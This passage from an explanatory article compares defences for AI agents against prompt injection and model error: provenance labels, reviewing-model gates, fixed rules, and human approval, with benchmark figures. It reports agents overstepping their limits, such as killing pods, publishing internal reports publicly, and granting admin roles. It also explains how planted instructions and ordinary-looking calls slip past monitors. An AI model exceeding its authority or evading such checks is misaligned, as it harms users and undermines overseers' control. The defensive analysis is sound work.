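Some tasks depend on what the messages contain. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, the planning model needs to determine whether the messages include such a request. In FIDES, it can query the quarantined model and restrict the output to yes or no. That output can't carry an instruction to forward the inbox, though a planted message could still change it from no to yes. The planning model can also open the stored text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the stricter checks apply to its later calls.

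CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same division. Its planning model turns the user's request into a program that sets out the plan, and nothing the tools return can change that plan. Policies then limit which data can be passed to each tool call. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point loss is small for this kind of defence, since Kolluri and colleagues put the reduction across such systems at up to 30%. Their own system, Prudentia, is meant to reduce the loss by having the agent take the policies into account when it plans.

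Better models also lose less performance under FIDES. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, mainly because o1 handled the stored variables better. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose even less.

The basic agent without policy checks carried out 152 of AgentDojo's injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks off and none with them on. Two choices in the study make that zero look better than it would in ordinary use. First, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. A developer with a real mailbox has no list of attacks to work from. Second, after checking by hand, they excluded three successes that AgentDojo had recorded. Across the systems they tested, the cases they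 excluded this way included attacks the policy had blocked, messages it allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text.

### Where tracking fails

If the labels and the policy are correct, tracking guarantees that a call that violates the policy won't run, whatever the model has read. Detection and training offer no comparable guarantee, because their success depends on how the model responds.

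The guarantee assumes that the user's messages, the models, the tool descriptions and the tools are trustworthy. If the user pastes a stranger's text into her request, the system treats that text as her own instruction. The labels would also fail to stop the fake Postmark package, because it was a tool.

Wrong labels are probably the most likely failure in practice. If a company labels all mail from colleagues as trusted, untrusted text gets that label too when a colleague forwards a message from outside or someone takes over his account. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can verify a sender's address. That check doesn't establish who wrote the text of the message. Labelling everything untrusted avoids this mistake but blocks more work. Confidentiality labels can also be wrong. If a file's list of readers is out of date, the assistant may send the file to a contractor who has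 left the project.

An agent can leak information without copying any data. If an outsider proposes a meeting and the agent declines because a confidential email mentions a board meeting that afternoon, the outsider learns that the user is busy, even though the reply contains no confidential text. Several such proposals would reveal more. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers direct flows of data, but not indirect ones like this. To cover both, a system would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

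False content can pass through a permitted call. In the three-email example, planted text might cause the quarantined model to produce an empty or misleading summary. The assistant would still send that summary to the right colleague, as the user requested, and every label would be correct.

Tracking also doesn't check whether an action is sensible. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's description because it was untrusted, so the agent judged by the amount, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This violated no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success, but the agent had acted without reading the most relevant field. Kolluri and colleagues say that such defences can't protect against a model that misinterprets its task, and that they can replace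 human approval only as protection against attacks.

### The four test calls

| Test call | Detection, marking and training | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded inbox | Probably stopped | Denied | Denied |
| Wrong Anna | Runs | Runs | Denied if she isn't a permitted reader |
| Tidied inbox | Runs | Depends on what the assistant has read | Runs |
| False statement | May be stopped | Depends on the request | Depends on who may read the planted message |

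The best current models would usually ignore the spam behind the forwarded inbox. If one didn't, either policy would stop the email.

Detection and training can't stop the assistant from sending the contract to the wrong Anna, because there is no planted text to find or ignore. Trusted action doesn't stop it either if the assistant took the address from a contact list that only the user can edit. If the assistant had to open her recent mail to find the contract, trusted action would block the call, but it would also block sending the contract to the right Anna.

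Tracking might stop the assistant from deleting messages while tidying the inbox, but only incidentally, because the result depends on whether the assistant reads them. If it picks messages by age without reading their text, the context stays trusted and the deletion runs. If it opens them to decide which are junk, the context becomes untrusted and trusted action denies the deletion. It would then also deny moving the messages into folders, which the user wanted, if the policy treats that as consequential. Permitted flow doesn't apply, since deleting a message sends nothing to anyone.

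Whether these policies stop the false statement largely depends on what the user asked for. If she asked only for a summary, trusted action blocks the message to accounts. If she asked the assistant to answer accounts' questions, her request already covers the action and the recipient, so trusted action allows the reply, and the false statement can enter through its body. Permitted flow then checks whether accounts may read the planted message, which they may if the attacker copied them in. Requiring the body to be trusted as well would stop the false statement, but the assistant could then never use anything from an incoming email in a reply.

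## Why a gate that ignores the cause of a call still helps

Detection and training don't prevent an email to the wrong Anna, but a gate can still stop it because it checks the call itself, whatever caused it. Anthropic relies on this in auto mode. It tuned its reviewing model to catch overreach and model error, for which it had real examples, but says the defence "applies regardless of which threat produced the action".

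### The argument and its premises

1. The harm comes about through a tool call.
2. Every such call passes the gate before it runs.
3. The gate can recognise some harmful calls from the call and the user's request alone.
4. So the gate reduces harm from every cause, including causes that nobody foresaw.

A call carries no record of its cause, so a gate that refuses to delete 300 messages for a user who asked for a tidy inbox will do so regardless of what led the model to propose the deletion. The gate is no help against a cause only if that cause never produces a call the gate can recognise. This argument doesn't establish how much the gate helps, and against some causes it may help very little.

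Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, give an example of a cause outside the usual four. They tested fixed rules on an agent that handles bookings for a simulated airline. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The cancellation rule looks up the booking and checks whether it qualifies, regardless of what the customer claims. Agents with the rule handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while those without it did so in at most 1 of 16.

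A gate can cover causes nobody foresaw, but someone still has to foresee the harm, such as a wrongful cancellation, and write a rule against it.

Other designs start from the same idea. *Agentao* treats the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand a policy, overgeneralise or follow an attacker's instructions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the agent may attempt any action, and puts the enforcement code outside the agent. Both designs can block a call without determining its cause.

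### Expected harm, cause by cause

For each cause c, let n be the number of harmful calls it is likely to produce over some period, d the average damage one of them does, and m the gate's miss rate for calls with that cause. Then

expected harm = Σ (n<sub>c</sub> × d<sub>c</sub> × m<sub>c</sub>), summed over all causes

An injection control shrinks only the injection term. A gate lowers m in every term where it recognises anything. (The formula assumes that missed calls do average damage. If a gate tends to miss the worst ones, the true figure is higher.)

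In a hypothetical office, agents propose 20 harmful calls in a year: 12 model errors, 6 cases of overreach and 2 injected calls. One control stops 90% of injected calls and nothing else. The other, a gate, stops half of all harmful calls, whatever their cause. The last column shows the total damage if an injected call does 50 times as much damage as any other harmful call.

| Control | Errors that run | Overreach that runs | Injected calls that run | Total calls | Total damage |
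|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 118 |
| Injection control | 12 | 6 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 28 |
| Gate | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 59 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 14 |

If every harmful call does equal damage, the gate prevents far more damage than the injection control, even though it is much weaker against injection. If an injected call does 50 times as much damage as any other harmful call, the injection control is better. The two are equal at a factor of about 11, because the injection control leaves 18 + 0.2d units of damage and the gate leaves 9 + d, where d is the damage of one injected call and any other harmful call does one unit. Using both is best in either case, at least if the gate works as well on injected calls that get past the injection control as on other harmful calls.

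Nobody knows the real factor. It may be high, because an attacker can aim for the most valuable data. But calls that no attacker prompted can also do serious damage. Anthropic describes a long session in which its own agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode stopped the commands before they ran.

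The table also leaves out the harmless calls that each control stops.

### What Anthropic withholds from its reviewing model

Auto mode's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the reviewing model to a bad decision. An agent about to delete something could write that the user had implicitly approved it, or that the target definitely belonged to the agent. The same mistake might produce both the call and the false explanation, without any intent to deceive.

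The reviewing model doesn't receive tool results for a different reason, which is that an attacker's text gets in through them. If the agent obeys a planted instruction to post the project's secret keys to a web address, the reviewing model receives the call but not the instruction. Anthropic points out that it doesn't need the instruction, because sending secret keys to an outside address doesn't fit what the user asked for, whatever prompted the call.

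Anthropic compared this setup with two others. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewing model got worse at catching overreach. The company guesses that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its actions favourably. When it instead removed the user's messages and left only the calls, the model missed the fewest harmful calls but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. So a gate needs the user's request much more than it needs the cause of a call.

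Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and if it used the 52 overreach cases from its March tests, a small difference between setups could be due to chance.

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this setup. Suppose the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the name by looking up the user's running jobs, or it may have made it up. The reviewing model can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't receive lookup results.

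A gate that ignores the cause of a call could help against a misaligned model, because it can stop a call that breaks a rule even if the model hides its aims when it writes out its reasoning. If the model's calls look harmless and only its reasoning reveals its aims, someone would have to monitor the reasoning.

### Results when nobody is attacking

If the argument is right, rules designed against injection should also prevent harm in runs that contain no planted text. Aljumaily and colleagues have data on this from 78 attack-free runs per defence. These are the results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

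| Defence | Runs with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Warning in the prompt | 35% | 59% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 37% | 54% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 31% | 37% |
| Tool list | 4% | 78% |
| Simple argument checks | 5% | 73% |
| Hardened argument checks | 4% | 68% |
| Task permissions | 0% | 71% |

The three injection controls made little difference to the model's own mistakes, and with so few runs even the drop from 40% to 31% could be due to chance. The fixed rules removed nearly all of these mistakes. They also raised task completion, with task permissions raising it by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 35). Aljumaily and colleagues attribute this to the blocked calls, because a model that can't take an unauthorised action is more likely to finish the task.

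The 0% for task permissions is partly a result of using the same list for the permissions and the scoring. The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, took no unauthorised actions under any defence, so the rules had none to prevent.

Such rules may still help better models even when there is no attacker. The 13 tasks were short, and stronger models still make mistakes on harder ones. In the airline benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, the booking system carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids, and reports no error. Four fixed rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The second result is less certain because nobody has repeated it and the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. OpenAI has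 also released better models since.

Almost all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the cancellation rule, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Only 2 of the 42 refusals made by a baggage rule were correct, so a gate that ignores the cause of a call can still block valid calls if a rule is badly written.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, because it tested the same kind of gate against both error and injection. In its system, a model translates a written policy into fixed rules, ordinary code checks those rules for defects, and more code then applies them to each call. On the airline benchmark, with no attacker, an agent running on the open-weights model Gemma 4 26B violated the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something without the gate, and in 2.6% with it. The gated agent made only a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks.

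On AgentDojo's banking tasks, planted instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none of the 288 runs with it. The agent still proposed a call containing the attacker's account or chosen password in 122 of those 288 runs, but the gate blocked the call each time.

The airline and banking rules came from different policies, so these figures show that one mechanism works against two causes, but not that a single rule does. A smaller result from the banking tests comes closer to showing that. The banking policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. The rule derived from it stopped the injected transfers and, in a run with no attack, a refund that the agent had mistakenly directed to the user's own account.

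Anthropic reports two more of its own incidents, neither involving an attacker. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, picked a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both calls. Anthropic chose these successes, and it doesn't list comparable incidents that auto mode failed to block.

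### Harm that never reaches the gate

An agent can do harm without making a harmful call. If the assistant's summary leaves out a lawyer's warning, the user may sign the contract herself, whether planted text or a mistake caused the omission. One attack in AgentDojo's travel tasks only asks the agent to recommend a particular place to the user. Yu and colleagues' gate had no call to refuse, and this attack accounted for four of the five that succeeded in those tasks. A gate also has no call to refuse when the agent fails to do something, such as reply before a deadline.

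The first premise limits the argument to harmful calls. These cause most of the irreversible damage an agent can do by itself, but an assistant that mainly reads and summarises can repeatedly mislead its user without making a harmful call.

The second premise, complete mediation, often fails in practice. Auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to its reviewing model, so many overreaching changes escaped review in the AmPermBench tests. Users also create gaps. Anthropic says 62% of Claude Code users have run the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

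When a coding agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, its instructions appear where a user's message would normally be. A gate on the second agent would then treat those instructions as the user's own request. Anthropic therefore has the reviewing model check the handover, while the task is still recognisable as the first agent's choice, and check the second agent's actions again before its results go back.

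A gate can also let a call through because it has no working rule for that call. In an early version of Yu and colleagues' rules, the model had attached a rule that reads a field called "recipient" to email tools whose field was called "recipients", and to other tools with no such field, so the rule never blocked anything on those tools. Attacks succeeded through a call in 14.3% of runs on the Slack tasks, 2.1% on travel and 7.3% on office work. After the researchers added an automatic check of each rule against the tool's fields, the rates fell to 0%, 0.7% and 0%, although the travel and office rules had also changed in other ways. Reddy and colleagues deliberately built their gates to let a call run if the gate's own code crashes.

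The miss rate in the formula has to include harmful calls the gate never checked. If a gate checks 60% of harmful calls and stops 80% of those, it stops 48% of all harmful calls, so its miss rate is 52%.

### Attackers can choose their calls

Mistakes happen regardless of what the gate can detect, but an attacker can look for calls that pass. If a gate detects nine out of ten equally common kinds of harmful call, one error in ten gets through, while an attacker who finds the tenth kind gets through every time.

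Measured miss rates don't always show this. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode missed 17% of real overreach but only 5.7% of artificial data theft. However, the thefts weren't tailored to the reviewing model, and sending secrets to a stranger is easier to recognise than a plausible action that exceeds what the user authorised. At launch, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the reviewing model may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or the model lacks context about the environment, and overreach tends to occur in those conditions.

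Yu and colleagues report injected calls that passed because they looked ordinary. The banking rule accepts any recipient in the account's history. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent responded to a planted instruction by paying someone the user had paid before. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. Of that, $40,000 was sent in a task where the user had only asked a question. The attacker didn't receive the money, but the user still lost it. In one travel task, the user had asked the agent to email an address, and planted text led it to send her passport and card numbers there. The policy allowed this because it only blocked sending such details to addresses she hadn't named.

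Against a persistent attacker, a gate may do more to limit the damage from successful attacks than to prevent them. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of a model that always obeys the attacker, every attack succeeded and did severe damage when there was no defence. With task permissions, 23% of attacks still succeeded, but none did severe damage because only minor calls remained available. In the formula, the gate lowered d as well as m. However, the researchers assigned damage scores to each tool, so a false report counted as minor whatever it said.

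Suppose the gate in the invented office still stops half of the errors and overreach but only a tenth of the injected calls, each of which does 50 times as much damage as an error or overreach. Alone, the gate reduces the total damage only from 118 units to 99. Added to the injection control, it still reduces the total from 28 to 18, and nearly all of that reduction comes from stopping errors and overreach.

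A misaligned model could also choose calls that look ordinary, and it would know far more about the task than a stranger sending emails.

### What the agent does after a refusal

The argument also assumes that a refused call doesn't lead to a worse one. That is usually true, but in one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the gate wrongly refused a call to delete file 11, which the user had asked for. The agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker wanted deleted. The gate allowed this because the user's message contained the number 1 in a numbered list.

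Reddy and colleagues describe a milder failure, in which the agent repeatedly ran into the same refusal and never completed the task in five attempts. With GPT-5.2, the agent did worse on three tasks where the rules fired than it did without the rules. These losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere, but any estimate of the gate's net effect should still include them as harmful or failed actions that the gate caused.

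### Two identical calls

Sometimes the gate can't decide correctly without knowing where a call came from. Say two users each ask the email assistant to send a draft contract "to Anna's lawyer", and for both of them it proposes the same call:

send_email(to: "m.holt@holtlaw.example", attachment: "draft_contract.pdf")

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Send the draft to Anna's lawyer" | "Send the draft to Anna's lawyer" |
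| Source of the address | The user's contact list, which names Holt as Anna's lawyer | A message from a stranger, telling the assistant that Holt is Anna's lawyer and needs the draft |
| Effect | The email the user wanted | A leak to a rival bidder's lawyer |

A gate that has only the request and the call must treat these two users alike. If it allows the email, the second user's contract leaks. If it refuses, the first user can't get her work done, and if it asks for approval, she has to answer a prompt about an ordinary email. Provenance labels would let the gate distinguish the two cases, because the first address comes from a trusted source and the second doesn't.

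Labels don't distinguish every such pair. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, and the account number appears only in that file. A genuine number and a planted one would both be text from the same untrusted document. Yu and colleagues' gate blocked both the genuine payment and the injected one. For comparison, they also tested Progent, with a model writing a separate policy for each request. Progent let the injected payment through because the request named no account, so the policy couldn't restrict the recipient. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 12 were in this task and another bill-payment task. To allow the genuine payment and block the injected one, a gate would need information from outside the file, such as a record of the supplier's real account.

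How often this problem arises depends on the agent's task. Yu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of refusing anything the user hadn't named or, for payments, anything that wasn't in the account's history.

| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeed, no gate | Attacks that succeed, gate | Tasks completed without an attack, no gate | Tasks completed without an attack, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
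| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses on the banking and travel tasks are small enough to be due to chance. On the Slack tasks, the gate makes the agent nearly useless, because normal work there involves opening links and messaging people the agent has just read about, and injected instructions call for the same actions.

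Their rule takes some account of the cause by checking whether the recipient came from the user, which is a rough substitute for establishing who wanted the call. Passing the tool results to the gate would give it more evidence, but would also expose it to the attacker's text, which Anthropic wanted to avoid.

A gate can instead receive facts about a call without the surrounding text. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that records where each argument came from before applying its rules. A model sorts the arguments by source but doesn't make the overall security decision. Anthropic similarly added repository information to its reviewing model. It notes that the same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. The check uses information from the repository itself, so it doesn't depend on planted text that may describe the repository as private.

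## Combining the controls

Provenance labels can distinguish a planted address from a genuine one, which an ordinary gate can't do, but they do little about honest mistakes. Most deployed agents therefore use several controls at once. A second control adds protection to the extent that it stops calls the first one misses.

### When miss rates multiply

Suppose two controls check every call and either can block it. A harmful call then runs only if both miss it. If the first misses a share m<sub>A</sub> of harmful calls and the second a share m<sub>B</sub>, then

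share missed by both = m<sub>A</sub> × m<sub>B</sub> + Cov(A, B)

A is 1 when the first control misses a harmful call and 0 when it catches the call, and B is the same for the second control. Their covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the misses coincide. It is zero if the controls fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other. The probability that both miss a harmful call equals the product of their miss rates only in that case. The covariance is positive if both tend to miss the same calls and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

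The misses of two controls can have a positive covariance even if neither control influences the other, because some harmful calls are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of all harmful calls are obvious and both controls catch every one, while each control independently misses a fifth of the other half. Each control then misses 10% of all harmful calls, and multiplying the two rates suggests that 1% get past both. The actual figure is 2%, because both controls miss 4% (a fifth of a fifth) of the harder half.

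A slight overlap in what two controls miss matters more when the controls are better. If each control has miss rate m and their misses have correlation r (covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1), the share missed by both is m² + r × m × (1 − m).

| Each control misses | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 10% |
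| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% | 1% |

For the second pair, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses about 11 times as common as multiplication predicts.

With two controls in place, a harmless call has to pass both, so the combined false alarm rate is at least the higher of the two individual rates and can be as high as their sum.

### A person and a reviewing model on the same commands

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands it showed to 1,053 paid testers, so the published counts show how much the two kinds of check overlap. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from those counts, assuming the two checks are independent.

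| Who caught the command | Actual | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 137 | 127 |
| Only the model | 800 | 810 |
| Only the tester | 6 | 16 |
| Neither | 110 | 100 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5.2% of those the model missed (6 of 116). If each command is an independent observation, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred studies. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If a few of them account for most of the model's misses, the evidence that the testers and the model tend to miss the same commands is weaker.

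The testers added so little mainly because they approved most of the commands they saw, rather than because their failures overlapped with the model's. The model alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%. If their failures had been independent, requiring both would still have stopped only 90.5%.

The two controls together stop far fewer commands if the person can overrule the model. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If their approval had been enough to run a blocked command, the pair would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053, fewer than the testers stopped by themselves. This estimate is pessimistic because the testers didn't know that auto mode had blocked the commands, but it suggests that a person deciding whether to run a blocked command needs to see why it was blocked.

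### Programs that failed together

Engineers relied on independent failure long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million randomly generated cases.

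Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates predicted about 126 if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Copying doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, since those that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities. In one, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. In another, programmers checking whether three points lie on a line forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

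Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and claim only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

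A person and a reviewing model are very different, but they can still miss the same problem. If both see only the command "make clean", neither can tell what the project's files will make it do, and neither could a second reviewing model with the same input. A trial run of the command, a provenance label or a supplier's account record adds information the first check didn't have, so it is more likely to catch what that check missed.

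Covariance measured on honest mistakes also says little about an attacker, who can look for calls that every control misses.

### Which control comes first

If every control checks every call and any of them can block it, their order doesn't affect which calls run. Order starts to matter when an early control can allow a call outright, because no later control then gets to check it. It also determines how much work is left for the slowest and least consistent control, the person. A sensible sequence is:

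1. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. They deny what the agent should never do and allow what can do no harm, such as reading a calendar.
2. Provenance labels or a reviewing model sort the rest.
3. A person decides the few calls that are irreversible, new (a first message to an address, for example) or shaped by untrusted data.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. If a person reviews all of them, one prompt in 1,000 is about a harmful call. If the first two stages instead block 5 of the harmful calls, wrongly allow 1, and pass the other 4 to the person along with 196 harmless ones, the person has only 200 prompts to review, and one in 50 is about a harmful call. But the person can't stop the harmful call that an earlier stage allowed, because they never see it.

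Claude Code is built roughly this way. According to Anthropic, deny rules and explicit ask rules apply before the reviewing model receives a call, so the model can't approve something a rule forbids.

Some customers add their own controls to auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who deny the most dangerous commands and leave the rest to auto mode. One of them reviews each comment the agent writes on colleagues' code. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode and checks every call when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own site, so they show how some satisfied users combine controls but not how much harm this prevents.

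### Meta's Rule of Two

The Rule of Two is a way of deciding when an agent needs a person at all. Meta lists three properties that together let an injected instruction do serious damage:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in a session without supervision. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

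Meta's Email-Bot starts with all three properties: untrusted input (A), access to private data (B) and the ability to send mail (C). Removing any one stops the attack in the forwarded-inbox case. Reading mail only from trusted senders would remove A. Running in a test environment with no private data would remove B. Sending mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, would restrict C.

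Either of the last two safeguards is enough to stop this attack if it works, but they fail on different calls. A recipient list stops the inbox from going to a stranger even if the user is tired, but it lets the false statement through to accounts. A person who reads the draft could catch the false statement, but might also approve the message to the stranger without checking it. Property C also covers making changes, so an assistant with a recipient list can still damage a mailbox if it has a tool for deleting messages.

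An agent may switch from one pair to another within a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes, excessive privileges, or milder results of injection such as false information in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta also expects problems with agents that run in the background, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

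### One approval for ten calls

If labels can show that a call is safe from injection, nobody needs to approve it for that reason. Kolluri and colleagues measure how many approvals this saves. Their main figure, the human-in-the-loop load, counts the calls that don't satisfy the label policy and would therefore go to a person:

load = Σ v<sub>i</sub>, summed over the tasks that the agent completes

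where v<sub>i</sub> is the number of such calls in task i. They also report the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals. With k = 0, the agent has to finish alone.

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks for approval of every call with real consequences. The second adds labels and asks only when a call fails the policy. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model, and Prudentia, their own system, also tells the model the policies so that it can plan around them. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini. The figure for Prudentia's approvals is calculated from the ratio they give.

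| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia's headline result, up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, comes from a different model, o4-mini. On that model, the approval load fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2 with Prudentia, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, Prudentia needed only about 10% fewer approvals than FIDES. The benefit therefore depends a good deal on the model, and both models are now old.

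Prudentia reduces the number of approval prompts partly by letting a person approve data instead of individual calls. Suppose an untrusted email lists ten tasks, each requiring a call with consequences. Once the agent has read the email, each call needs approval. The agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email. If she does, the software relabels it as trusted, and the ten calls run without further prompts.

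One careful review may well work better than ten hurried approvals. But all the risk then rests on that review, because any attacker's item the reviewer overlooks becomes a trusted instruction. The reviewer also hasn't seen the agent's tool calls yet, just as someone approving a plan hasn't. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for confidential data because whether it is right to share something depends too much on the situation.

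The load measures only how often the software requests approval. The study assumes that the person answers correctly, approving legitimate calls and stopping every injected one. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 prompts were no better at stopping overreach than those who received 18, so fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Because labels don't cover model errors, an assistant that uses them to reduce approvals needs another check to catch errors such as choosing the wrong Anna.

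### A simulated reviewer behind strict rules

Aljumaily and colleagues used a simulation with no human participants to study what human review adds to fixed rules when a model always obeys the attacker. They assumed that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls, and that this rate falls as harmless prompts accumulate and falls further with each attack attempt. They scored harm from 0 to 10 by the severity of the worst action that ran.

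| Controls | Average harm | Episodes with severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task permissions | 0.69 | 0% |
| Task permissions, review of the most dangerous tools | 0.69 | 0% |
| Task permissions, review of those tools and of most actions after untrusted input | 0.26 | 0% |
| Review with labels, no fixed rules | 10.00 | 100% |

Human review of only the most dangerous tools added no protection, because the permissions had already blocked every attack that used them. The remaining attacks were mostly permitted actions with false or misleading content, such as an untrue report. Sending these actions to a person for approval whenever the session had read untrusted text cut the remaining harm by 62% and required about 0.6 approval prompts per harmless task.

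Review alone failed because the attacker could keep asking. Even if a reviewer never tires and catches 90% of the attacker's requests, at least one of 25 will get through about 93% of the time. A cap limits how many requests reach the reviewer, and code automatically denies the rest. With a cap of one per episode, average harm under review alone fell from 10 to 2.25, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 99.5% to 95.4%. In a separate set of runs where task permissions applied before review, the same cap reduced harm from 0.24 to 0.04.

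Review also made up for some missing rules. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, review cut harm from 1.6 to 0.8. It made no difference when no rules were present.

The size of these gains depends on how well the hypothetical reviewer performs. Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer with that catch rate would bring the 0.69 down to about 0.6 at best. Worse reviewers would strengthen the conclusion that review can't replace the rules.

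The same researchers also tested combined layers on two small, real models. With the larger model, 12 of 156 attacks succeeded against task permissions alone, and none succeeded once spotlighting and a detector were added. But spotlighting and the detector also stopped every attack without the permissions, so the test can't show whether combining all three helped. With the smaller model, adding the same two layers to the permissions cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 71% to 44%.

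### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test current commercial agents. The test covered 72 scenarios with injected instructions, each tried 10 times. A successful attack would have led to stolen data, fraud or similarly irreversible harm. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

| Agent | Without a reviewing model | With a reviewing model |
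|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | 0.09% of attacks succeed, on average | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For the Claude models, 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewing model had almost nothing left to stop. The test is good evidence of how well these models resist this set of attacks, but it shows very little about what auto mode adds. Auto mode also includes the detector that scans tool results, so stopping even those two attacks can't be credited to the reviewing model alone.

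With Codex, the second layer had more attacks left to stop, and successful attacks fell by about 70%. However, the setting without the reviewer also gave the agent full access to the computer, so the reviewer may not account for the whole drop.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the comparison, so none of the tested models faced attacks tailored to it. Both products also used the same browser connection, without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own. With only 72 scenarios, attacks that never succeeded against a model in the test could still succeed in about 4% of new scenarios.

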